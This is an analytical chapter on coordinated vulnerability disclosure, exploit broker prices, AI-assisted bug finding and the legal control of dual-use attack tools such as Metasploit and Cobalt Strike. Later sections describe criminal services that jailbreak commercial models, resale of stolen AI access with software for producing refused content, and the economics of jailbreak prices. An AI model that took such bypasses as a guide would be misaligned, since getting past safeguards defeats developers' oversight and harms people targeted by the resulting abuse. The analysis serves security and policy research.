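Google and Anthropic both allow only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30 previously. It will negotiate a longer timeline for software that is hard to update and for flaws in internet protocols. Its deadlines do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed.

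Both organisations say that AI has made rediscovery more likely. The formula from the earlier illustration gives an idea of how large the increase would have to be to justify a shorter limit. At a rediscovery rate of 0.2 a year, the chance that somebody else finds a bug within 90 days is about 5%. A 30-day limit would reduce that to under 2%, which hardly seems worth the disruption. At a rate of 2 a year, the shorter limit would look much better, because it would reduce the chance from about 39% to 15%.

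Neither organisation has given a figure for the rise. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug bounty now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This is only indirect evidence, because some of the increase must come from people sending more reports in total, and duplicates also include bugs so easy to find that nobody would have kept them secret. Even so, the rate has probably risen at least a little.

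Project Zero also argues that attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit almost at once, so the extra 30 days mostly gave users a false sense of secrecy. This is a better reason to publish details soon after a patch than to publish them before one. The team had defended its old policy by saying that disclosing a few unfixed bugs barely helped attackers, partly because turning one of its reports into a practical attack took a lot of work. If language models have made that step easy, publicly describing an unfixed bug is more dangerous than it used to be. Vendors raised a similar concern when Project Zero consulted them, which is why the 30-day limit does not take effect until 2028.

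Anthropic will set shorter deadlines for severe bugs, whereas Project Zero does not let severity affect the deadline, because it does not change how likely attackers are to find a bug. In the earlier calculation, the rate of harm h multiplied both the harm from waiting and the harm from publishing, so Project Zero seems to be right about when to publish a single bug. But a vendor with two programmers and forty open reports cannot fix them all in a month, and a shorter deadline for the most severe bugs gives it a reason to fix those first. Under a uniform deadline, it may fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones from other finders, as some vendors warned. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who predicts that maintainers will eventually burn out and give up.

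### Whether deadlines work

By 29 July 2025 Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under its 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch. It counts the other 95.5% as fixed in time, including those that vendors fixed in a two-week grace period after the deadline. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities reported since the grace period became available, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, so quite a few vendors seem to use whatever time they have.

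These numbers have no comparison group. Vendors were probably getting faster anyway, and a report from Google may get unusual attention. Project Zero's comparison over time is a little more persuasive. One vendor responded 40% faster to bugs in the same product over seven years, and another issued security updates twice as often. Dark Reading's *Google's Project Zero Policy Change Mandates 90-Day Disclosure* also reports that vendors dealt with 97.7% of issues within the deadline in 2019, whereas some had taken more than six months in 2014.

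Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to test whether many different vendors patched faster once a flaw was public. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet issued a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than other vendors. Disclosure was not random, and some flaws became public for reasons that would have hurried the vendor anyway. But the effect is large, and it agrees with what Google's researchers saw when they stopped letting vendors decide when flaws would be disclosed.

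Publication can also do harm, and Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured both its benefits and its harms in *Before We Knew It*. They used records from 11 million Windows computers that ran Symantec's security software. For vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, they identified malicious files that exploited them, then searched the records for when each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the vulnerability was disclosed, attackers had used the vulnerability as a zero-day. They found 18 such vulnerabilities, 11 of which were not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest for about two and a half years.

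After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Most of the zero-day attacks had hit only a few computers, presumably chosen as targets, and other attackers began using the bugs once they were public. The study could only detect attacks that arrived in files Symantec later recognised, so it missed some zero-days. Its counts also leave the total harm uncertain, since many of the later attacks must have hit patched computers, and one unnoticed theft from a ministry may matter more than a thousand failed attempts on home computers. Even so, the results show that secrecy and publication both carry risks, because attackers can use a secret bug for most of a year and publishing it attracts many more attackers.

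The harm from those later attacks depends on how many users have installed the patch. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten common programs, such as browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers over five years. By the time an exploit appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers with the patch was at most 14%. The share was considerably higher for programs that updated themselves. Some computers had two programs that contained the same faulty code, and their owners patched one and left the other unpatched. So even when a disclosure deadline leads to a prompt patch, most users may still lack it when the attacks begin.

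### Meltdown and Spectre

The procedure is hardest to follow when many vendors need to act together. In 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero and several groups of researchers independently found that most modern processors could leak secrets. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and carries them out early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in a small, fast memory called the cache, and a program can detect these by timing its own reads. An attack called Meltdown let a program read the operating system's memory, and another called Spectre let it make other programs reveal data.

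Horn reported the problem to the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. No single company could fix it, because operating systems had to separate their memory from that of ordinary programs, browsers had to make precise timing harder, and chip makers had to change the low-level code inside their processors. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, far beyond the usual 90 days. Project Zero had extended the deadline in only ten of the 2,103 cases it had counted by 2025, and this was the longest extension, at 216 days.

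The flaw became known early, largely because part of the repair was done in public. Programmers were making a large change to Linux unusually quickly and with little explanation, and outsiders began to guess why. In late December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that his company's processors did not need the change, and his explanation hinted at the flaw. The news site The Register published an account on 2 January, and the companies disclosed everything the next day, six days earlier than planned.

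Several smaller cloud companies, the OpenBSD project and CERT/CC itself needed time to prepare but learned of the flaws only when the public did. CERT/CC's first advice was to replace the processor. Intel had months of warning, but later in January it told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with third parties, arguing that embargo groups lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. All three risks were visible here. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each of 50 organisations independently had a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. But the people who have to write the other patches still need to be told.

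### Legal protection for finders

A deadline only works if the finder can publish without legal risk. The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. Testing someone else's website for flaws can easily fall under it. Copyright law adds another risk, because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally makes it illegal to get around a technical lock on a copyrighted work, including the software inside a car or a voting machine.

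In August 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on flaws in Boston's subway fare cards. The transit authority sued them, and a federal judge ordered them not to reveal the details. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. By then the authority had made a confidential report on the flaws public by including it in its court filings.

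Researchers' legal position has since improved. From 2016 an exemption to section 1201 has allowed good-faith security research on many devices, though it needs renewal every three years and does not cover distributing the tools. In May 2022 the US Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the computer-misuse law for good-faith research. To qualify, someone must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Searching for flaws to extort money from the owner does not count. The department can change the policy, defendants have no right to rely on it in court, and it does not stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing.

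Vendors can close part of that gap with a safe-harbour clause in their disclosure policies, which typically authorises testing within certain limits. A researcher might have to use only her own accounts, stop as soon as she sees someone else's data, and allow time for a fix before she publishes. The clause helps legally because the offence requires a lack of authorisation. But a vendor can authorise testing only of its own systems, and a test of its website may also reach a cloud company's servers. Google's *Escaping the Doom Loop* announced a legal defence fund for independent security researchers, which suggests that the promises and exemptions had not removed the legal risk.

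### Conditions for the procedure to work

Coordinated disclosure has worked fairly well for software because software usually meets certain conditions. We can ask whether the same conditions hold for any other kind of flaw, including a flaw in an AI model.

- Can the person who receives the report reproduce the flaw and agree that it is one? The picture that crashes the photo viewer will usually crash it on the vendor's computer too, and Project Zero says that it rarely disagrees with developers about severity.
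- Does a known party have the power to repair it? One vendor can usually fix one program. For Meltdown and Spectre, dozens of companies had to act, and the embargo lasted seven months and still leaked.
- Does the repair remove the flaw, and can the vendor finish it before the deadline?
- Does the repair reach the copies people use? Automatic updates made a large difference in the study by Nappa and colleagues, and a copy that nobody can update gains nothing from an embargo.
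- Is anyone else likely to find the flaw during the embargo?
- Can finders publish without being sued, prosecuted or shut out of the system they are testing? Without a believable threat of publication, vendors go back to setting their own timetable.
- Do the people involved have a shared way to name the flaw and a neutral party to turn to?

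## The trade in exploits

People can sell a vulnerability to the software's vendor, to a broker who supplies governments, or to criminals. These buyers pay very different amounts, largely because each is buying something different.

### What each buyer wants

A vendor with a bug bounty pays for reports of flaws so that it can repair its own product. For the crash in the photo viewer, a clear report and a small proof of concept would usually be enough. The vendor needs the finder to keep the flaw secret only until the patch is out. Until 2014 most bounties were less than $10,000, although vendors offered up to $100,000 for a few kinds of flaw.

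A broker wants a finished exploit that nobody else knows about. Its customers are mostly intelligence agencies, police forces and the companies that supply them with spyware. They need the exploit to work on a particular phone without crashing it, and to keep working for as long as possible. Emails that leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show how buyers protected themselves. They tested the exploit on delivery, paid in instalments, and stopped paying if the vendor patched the vulnerability early. If the price is $120,000, payable over twelve months, and a patch appears after five, the seller gets only $50,000. She therefore bears much of the risk that someone else finds the bug.

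Sellers also have to move quickly. D'Antoine (2026) writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that an exploit becomes more likely to lose its value every week it is on the market, while customers rarely specify what they want and cannot inspect an exploit before they buy it.

Criminals mainly want exploits that work reliably now. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says that extortion forces criminals to keep changing victims, which makes it hard to use a zero-day quietly for long. He says their best option is therefore to attack many victims at once. Criminals can also make do with exploits for known vulnerabilities, because many users are slow to patch.

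CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) gives criminal prices for exploits, as tracked by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE. An exploit for a known flaw in a web application costs between $500 and $10,000, and less if the seller plans to sell it to many buyers. Zero-days for corporate equipment, or for taking over a computer remotely, start at $50,000 and can exceed $100,000.

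BI.ZONE also looked at whether the zero-days that criminals advertised between January and October 2026 had since become public. It could check 70% of the adverts, and 77% of those still had no public description by November, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Some of the unmatched adverts may be scams for exploits that don't exist, so the figure is weak evidence of how long criminals' secrets last. It does suggest that vendors don't learn of most of what is on offer.

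### Price lists

Zerodium, founded in 2015 by the people behind the French exploit seller Vupen, was the first broker to publish a full list of prices. Later rivals include Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, and Operation Zero, in St Petersburg. The table compares the brokers' highest offers for phone exploits with Apple's highest bounties.

| Year | Buyer | Highest advertised payment |
|---|---|---|
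| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million (iPhone) |
| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million (iPhone) |
| 2016 | Apple's bounty | $200,000 |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million (Android) |
| 2019 | Apple's bounty | $1 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million (iPhone or Android) |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million (iPhone) |
| 2025 | Apple's bounty | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |

These prices are maximums, and partly advertisements. They generally apply to a complete chain, a set of exploits that together take over an up-to-date phone, often without its owner touching anything. Zerodium announced in 2015 that it had paid the full $1 million, which many people doubted. In 2019 it was reportedly spending between $1 million and $3 million a month on exploits, enough for at most one Android chain at the top price, so most sales must have been far smaller. Zerodium took down its website in January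 2025, leaving only a page with an encryption key.

Even so, the top offers rose a great deal in a decade, because phones became harder to break into and more governments wanted to do it. The seller's labour explains much less of the price. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Ablon and Bogart (2017) found that the median time to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit was 22 days in the collection they examined. They attribute most of the price of a zero-day exploit to its usefulness and the shortage of alternatives.

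Apple's bounties for ordinary reports have never matched the brokers' highest offers, but a researcher who reports a flaw to Apple can take public credit and doesn't have to wonder who will use her work. Reporters Without Borders criticised the broker Zerodium for selling exploits to governments that spied on journalists.

### How long a secret lasts

How long a broker's customer can use an exploit depends partly on the rate at which others rediscover the vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart obtained rare data on this from a private group of vulnerability researchers, which they call BUSBY. The data covered more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of them still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart considered the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

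The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after someone first found the vulnerability. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a vulnerability, such as its type or the software it was in, reliably predicted whether it would last. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the stockpile in a typical year, and under 1% in a typical 90 days. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years, so buyers who rely on brokers may get exploits that don't last long.

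Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher rate from public records. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, almost all of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7% had reports from at least two independent finders. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only two of OpenSSL's 57 vulnerabilities had a second finder. Their first version, in July 2017, gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, which they corrected in October after discovering that Google's automatic testing system had generated some of the duplicates. The often-quoted figure of about 20% is near the top of their range.

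The two teams studied different vulnerabilities. BUSBY's researchers kept only those they could exploit, and they may have used methods that others did not. Herr and colleagues counted any serious bug reported to a vendor, including bugs that would be hard to exploit. Many finders look for these with similar automated tools, so they tend to find the same ones. Herr and colleagues quote figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd that fit this explanation. Finders duplicated 16.9% of its most severe bugs but 28.1% of those one grade lower.

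The two studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found vulnerabilities that a private group already had, while Herr and colleagues measured how often two people reported the same bug. Neither team could detect cases where a spy agency found another agency's exploit and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that critics of government stockpiles fear these cases most.

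The difference between the rates matters over the life of an exploit. If the chance of rediscovery is r each year, and the years are independent, the chance that a secret stays exclusive for t years is (1 − r)^t. Over 6.9 years this gives:

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Chance of staying exclusive for 6.9 years |
|---|---|
| 5.7% | 67% |
| 12.7% | 39% |
| 20% | 21% |

At the rate in the table's top row, a government could reasonably expect to keep most of its secrets, but at the rate in the bottom row it would lose roughly four out of five. The middle rate is close to the break-even point in the earlier illustration, where secrecy and publication with a patch did about equal harm.

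The formula assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues recorded came within a month of the first report, and only ten of Chrome's 195 came after six months. If the easily found bugs are rediscovered early and the rest are hard to find, 21% is too low. But finders have little reason to report a bug after its patch comes out, so late rediscoveries may be missing from the records.

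The 67% is also open to doubt. If exploits died at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 14% of them a year, and only 37% would last 6.9 years. This rate may be higher than the 5.7% because the 5.7% is a median across years that varied widely, and because an exploit can also die without rediscovery, for example when its finder publishes it. A buyer estimating how long an exploit will last should probably use the 37%.

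Applying either estimate to a particular government's collection is also risky. Herr and colleagues originally combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities America's National Security Agency was using. They suggested that rediscovery of vulnerabilities the government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped the calculation from the revised version because nobody outside government knows how its vulnerabilities differ from the rest.

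### The Williams case

An exploit can also stop being secret because someone sells it. Peter Williams, an Australian, held a senior post at Trenchant, the part of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and selected allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight of its tools and sold them to Operation Zero. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to just over seven years in prison, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026).

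Prosecutors said that Williams sold the tools for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and that L3Harris lost $35 million. That is at most $500,000 a tool for Williams and a loss of about $4.4 million a tool for his employer. Operation Zero has advertised up to $20 million for tools that break into phones. The prices are only loosely comparable, because court documents describe what Williams sold as components and don't reveal what they attacked. But his is one of the few known prices from an actual sale, and it suggests that advertised maximums are a poor guide to what a seller will get. A thief also has to accept a discount, since he can't offer the goods openly to several buyers.

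The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The Treasury's statement, reprinted in HSToday's *Treasury Imposes Cyber Related Sanctions on Russian and UAE Individuals, Entities*, describes Operation Zero as selling only to customers outside NATO countries and never telling vendors about the flaws. Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

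A rediscovery rate would not include any of this. If, for illustration, each exploit also had a 3% chance of being stolen each year, the 67% chance of staying exclusive would fall to 54%. A thief is also likely to take many exploits at once, as happened here and in the larger leaks of government tools, whereas the holder usually loses only one at a time to rediscovery.

### Whether AI has moved prices

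AI has sharply reduced the cost of finding some vulnerabilities. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security built an automated system in three days and used it to search plugins, which are add-ons for the website software WordPress. In 72 hours it found more than 300 critical zero-days at an average of about $20 each, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026). Steven Yu of TrendAI cautioned that the cost depends heavily on code quality. Volunteers without a security budget write many of these plugins.

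Chrome is much harder to attack, but the cost of finding flaws there may be falling too. *The falling cost of a hack* reports Xint's tests of seven generally available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. Eight months earlier, the best model had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. By September 2026, one model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells automated testing and chose the flaw itself, so the result shows a trend on one bug, not the average cost of finding a Chrome vulnerability.

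The price buyers pay has not clearly followed. BI.ZONE reported in August that prices on the criminal market had stayed level. Exploits had dropped from 18% of the adverts on criminal forums in 2025 to 13% in 2026, but the company attributed this to the police and others shutting large forums, which pushed sellers into private channels. It said demand was steady because known AI tools could not yet write a complete working exploit. That explanation may not hold for much longer, because an open-weight model produced some complete attacks in the browser test that Lbath and colleagues reported three months later.

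Steady prices are less surprising if scarcity sets them. Someone who spends $4 to find a bug that a $350 search missed eight months earlier has no reason to charge less while few others can supply the same thing. Prices should fall only when a given target has many more working exploits than buyers want.

AI could also shorten the useful life of each exploit. D'Antoine calls a zero-day in heavily searched software a "half-day". The vendor still doesn't know about it, but so many people are pointing AI models at the same code that the buyer has to assume someone will find it soon. She also raises the possibility that the bug leaks through the AI model used to find it, since another company may own the model. If the yearly rate of loss rose from 14% to 50%, the average life of an exploit would fall from about seven years to two.

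D'Antoine expects volatile prices but gives no figures, and it isn't clear whether prices would rise or fall. An exploit that lasts two years should be worth less than one that lasts seven, but a customer who needs continuous access to a phone would have to buy replacements more often. Herr and colleagues had already suggested that faster rediscovery might raise the price of a fresh exploit while shortening how long it stays valuable.

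### Buying everything

In 2014 Dan Geer, a security specialist at In-Q-Tel, the venture fund set up by the CIA, suggested that the US government corner the market in software vulnerabilities by offering ten times any competing bid. It would then publish the vulnerabilities it bought so that vendors could fix them.

Under the proposal, publication would address a basic weakness of buying secrets, which is that the seller can keep a copy and sell it again. The copy loses most of its value once users have a patch. The government's purchases would also make it expensive for other governments to compete.

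Geer recognised that buying up vulnerabilities would work only if they were fairly scarce, because buying a few makes no practical difference if there are thousands more. The evidence on scarcity is mixed. The supply of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD shrank over seven and a half years, but Ablon and Bogart point out that the low rediscovery rate they found could mean either that vulnerabilities are plentiful or that they are very hard to find.

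BI.ZONE counted 5,681 vulnerabilities with severity scores of 9 or 10 between January and August 2026. Buying them all would cost about $570 million at $100,000 each, or about $5.7 billion at $1 million each. On these estimates, the United States could afford either sum if it thought the purchases would prevent enough harm.

But these totals hold only if the price doesn't change how many vulnerabilities people look for. TrendAI's 300 plugin flaws cost about $6,000 to find. A government that paid $10,000 for each would owe $3 million, and a sensible finder would spend that money searching more plugins. Much of the government's spending would go on bugs that attackers would never have bothered to find. A promise to pay a multiple of any rival bid is also easy to abuse, since a friend of the seller can make the bid. A fixed price list for widely used software would avoid the worst of these problems,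 though the buyer would have to predict which bugs matter.

The effect on staff is harder to avoid. When Zerodium published its prices, software companies worried that large payments would tempt developers and testers to leave their jobs. A tester earning $150,000 a year could make 13 years' salary from a $2 million exploit. She might find more bugs as a freelancer, but her old employer would have fewer people to fix them. Even checking reports takes time. Yu's team needed 30 to 60 minutes to verify each plugin flaw, or 150 to 300 hours for the whole batch.

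No government has tried buying every vulnerability, so nobody has measured how many people would change jobs in response. The case seems strongest for a small programme aimed at phones, browsers and other widely used products that are hard to break into. Finders are less likely to swamp such a programme with easily found bugs, and each purchase would protect many users. AI weakens the case for a general programme, because a high fixed price is most dangerous when the cost of finding bugs is falling fast.

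### What people sell around AI models

Much of the illicit trade around hosted AI models involves selling access to them. A program normally connects to a hosted model with a key, a long password that identifies the account to charge. Someone who steals the key can use the model while the owner pays. The security firm Sysdig caught attackers using stolen cloud accounts this way, and in May 2024 it estimated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day.

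Someone who steals access to an AI service can use it or resell it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had taken customers' keys, used them to reach its AI image service, and sold the access together with software for making images the service was meant to refuse. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

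Other sellers package a model as a criminal service with its own name and subscription. Zilong Lin and three colleagues at Indiana University examined 212 such services in a study published in 2024. They identified eight underlying models and collected 182 prompts that the services used to bypass safeguards. Some sellers used open-weight models with few or no safeguards, and others jailbroke commercial models. Customers were mostly paying for convenience, because the sellers had not trained a powerful criminal model.

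According to the Treasury, the exploit broker Operation Zero also tried to develop ways to extract personal information that users had uploaded to AI applications. This is closer to its ordinary business, since conversations with a chatbot can reveal as much as the messages on a phone.

Sellers make money differently from resold model access than from zero-days. A broker may get more by keeping an exploit exclusive, while someone with a stolen account can sell access to many people before the owner notices the bill. The developer can then cancel the key without repairing anything. If a buyer pays $50 for access that lasts a week, that price reflects both what the model can do and how quickly the developer spots stolen accounts.

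### What a jailbreak's price would measure

People sometimes treat the price of a phone exploit as a rough measure of the phone's security. The price does carry some information, because a spy who wants the messages on a particular phone can't break into an easier model instead. But it can be hard to interpret. In 2019 Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time, which could have meant that Android had become harder to attack, or that Zerodium's customers already had enough iPhone exploits.

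Someone who wants help from an AI model can usually get it elsewhere. A fraudster who needs a thousand convincing emails can use any model that writes well, including an open-weight one on his own computer. He won't pay much more to break a well-guarded model than he would for the cheapest adequate substitute. A low price for a jailbreak may therefore be very weak evidence of how strong the safeguards are.

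The browser test in the survey by Lbath and colleagues shows how tight this limit can be. The open-weight GLM 5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and the restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 14%, or about 8.3 and 7.1 attempts per success. If each attempt cost $100 with either model, access to Mythos would save an attacker about $120 per successful attack. The attacker would have little reason to pay a large sum for a way past Mythos's safeguards, however good they were. Mythos could have a much larger advantage on other tasks, and a way past its safeguards could then sell for much more.

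There are other reasons not to compare the two prices directly. Many jailbreak sellers include an account and computing time, so a buyer can't tell how much of the payment is for the jailbreak. Prompts are easy to copy, and the developer of a hosted model can block them centrally once it sees them, which both lower the price even if the jailbreak was hard to find. Developers also pay bounties for model flaws, but they set the amount themselves, without a broker bidding against them.

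A jailbreak's price would be a better measure of a model's safeguards if the buyer needed something that only that model could do, the seller offered the jailbreak separately from an account, and several buyers were competing for it. Even then, it would measure the safeguards only for that task, because a model can reliably refuse requests about one kind of attack and still be easy to jailbreak for another. There might therefore be no single price for breaking a model.

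## Attack tools with legitimate uses, and attempts to control them by law

Brokers trade in secret exploits, but many of the tools that criminals use come from defenders who published them for free or sold them openly. Governments have tried several times to restrict such tools by law, and their first drafts usually restricted defenders as well as criminals.

### Why defenders write attack tools

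To find out whether intruders could break into its network, a company can pay penetration testers to try. A red team goes further and imitates a particular kind of attacker, often for weeks. Both need tools that behave like an attacker's, because a harmless imitation wouldn't show whether the company's alarms work.

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned a network for well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them, but did not break in. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the release. Newspapers predicted a wave of attacks, but none followed. The tool had apparently not led many owners to fix their systems either, because when Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites in late 1996, he found serious weaknesses in roughly two thirds.

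Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, is a tool for breaking into computers. It separates the exploit from the payload, the program that runs once the exploit has worked, so a user can combine them as needed. An administrator can use it to check that a patch works. Without it, she might have to run a stranger's code from a mailing list without knowing what else the code might do.

The French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote Mimikatz to show Microsoft that the way Windows stored passwords was insecure. To save users from retyping their passwords, Windows kept them in memory in a form that a program could decrypt, so an intruder who controlled one computer could collect them and log in to others. Microsoft told Delpy that this was not a real problem, since the intruder would already need control of the machine. He published Mimikatz in 2011, and in 2013 Microsoft released a version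 of Windows that no longer kept those passwords by default. Criminals also adopted the tool, and NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through company networks in 2017, contained code based on it.

### Whether publication arms criminals

People who publish attack tools argue that capable attackers already have their own, so keeping tools secret mainly deprives defenders of them. They add that a widely known tool is easier to recognise than one an attacker wrote for a single job. For example, Mimikatz can forge a login ticket for a company's network that lasts ten years by default. Real tickets last a few hours, so defenders who check for unusually long expiry dates can catch attackers who don't change the default.

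Critics reply that most attackers are not that capable. A ready-made tool helps people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who can use a technique but could not have developed it. It also helps skilled attackers, who don't have to write their own and are harder to identify when others use the same program.

Criminals do use these tools. In 2020 the security firm Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers that controlled malicious software, and found Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for red teams, on 13.5% of them and Metasploit on 10.5%. Some of these servers must have belonged to legitimate testers. The same year Paul Litvak, of the security firm Intezer, compared 129 open-source attack tools with samples of malicious software. Attackers of every level had borrowed from the tools but mostly avoided those that took real understanding to use.

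Neither study shows how many attacks would have failed without public tools. Litvak's result still gives the critics some support, because convenience would matter less if attackers could easily write replacements. It also suggests a compromise, in which researchers publish a technique in a form that experts can study but beginners can't simply run.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is an attack tool that its makers tried to sell only to defenders. Raphael Mudge developed it in 2012, and the company now called Fortra bought it in 2020. A tester first gets a small program called Beacon onto a computer, perhaps through a deceptive email. Beacon contacts the tester's server at intervals, collects instructions and carries them out, for instance by copying files or moving to another machine. The tester can make this traffic look like ordinary web browsing, to find out whether the company being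 tested would notice an intruder who was already inside.

Cobalt Strike's seller vets customers before granting a licence, and each copy contains a customer number that can help trace a leak. Criminals still got the tool, mostly as "cracked" copies with the licence check removed. SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years* notes that these were usually older versions, and that state-sponsored groups used them too. Microsoft estimated that attackers had used cracked copies over two years to try to infect about 1.5 million devices. In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service, took over more than 80% of its IT system and forced over 100,000 people offline.

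Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were older versions, so defenders could single them out. In November 2022 Google published signatures that let security software recognise 34 versions of the tool. It deliberately left out the newest version because paying customers used it.

The law could make a similar distinction. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York granted an order against the infrastructure behind cracked copies to Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share security information. The companies relied partly on copyright, because the criminals' pirated software also copied Microsoft's code. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes this as a change of method for the company, which had previously targeted the control servers of one malware family at a time.

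The police followed in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which Britain's National Crime Agency led and Europol coordinated. In one week they reported 690 internet addresses in 27 countries to the companies hosting them, which took down 593, or about 86%.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years. TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* traces the figure to a post by two Fortra employees. Fortra owns the product and is well placed to count copies of it, but it also helped run the campaign and had an interest in the result.

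The 80% figure is also easy to misread because, according to ITPro, it refers to copies observed on a daily basis. That number depends on how long each server stays up as well as on how many criminals start one. If criminals start 100 servers a day and each lasts 25 days, 2,500 will be running at any time. If each lasts only five days, 500 will be running, which is 80% fewer even though criminals are trying as often as before. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) says that takedowns did get faster, leaving attackers in the United States less than a week, and credits automated notices to hosting companies. Faster takedowns are a real nuisance for attackers, but they could account for much of the drop without any fall in the number of attempts.

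Attackers could also switch tools. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that some were adopting Sliver, a free alternative, and somebody cracked Brute Ratel, a commercial rival, the same year. Fortra's count leaves out these tools, so it can't show whether total attacks fell.

The campaign made cracked copies of Cobalt Strike harder to use without taking the tool away from licensed testers. It depended on investigators being able to find Cobalt Strike servers, which have to stay online to control infected computers. A stolen AI model would be harder to find because it can run offline on a private computer.

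### Bans on "hacking tools"

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to outlaw making or distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crimes. It is an offence only if the person intends the program to be used for such a crime. The article explicitly exempts authorised testing and lets countries opt out of most of its provisions.

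Germany's version, section 202c of its criminal code, took effect in August 2007 and made it a crime to prepare a hacking offence by producing, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose was to commit one. The section had no explicit exception for security testing, and it was unclear how a court would decide the purpose of a program like Metasploit, which works the same way for testers and criminals. Some German researchers took their tools offline or moved them abroad. A trade magazine filed a criminal complaint against the government's own information security agency for helping people obtain a password cracker, but prosecutors declined to act.

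In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court dismissed complaints from people who feared prosecution, and interpreted the law narrowly. The law covered a program only if its developer intended it for crime and had shown that intention outwardly, for example in advertising; being suitable for crime was not enough. This made the law tolerable for testers, but it also meant that a criminal could download most of the tools he needed without risking prosecution until he used them.

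### Weak encryption for export

In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it freely at home, but products for most foreign customers had to scramble messages with short keys, typically 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would get through all the 40-bit keys in about a second, all the 56-bit keys in 20 hours, and all the 128-bit keys in about 10 billion billion years.

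The US government limited the strength of exported encryption so that its spies could read foreign messages, but the limit also left foreign banks and shoppers with weak protection. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used ordinary workstations to break a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days. Supporters of strong encryption showed how odd the rule was by printing the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which they could legally export, and scanning it back in abroad. The government had relaxed most of the restrictions by 2000.

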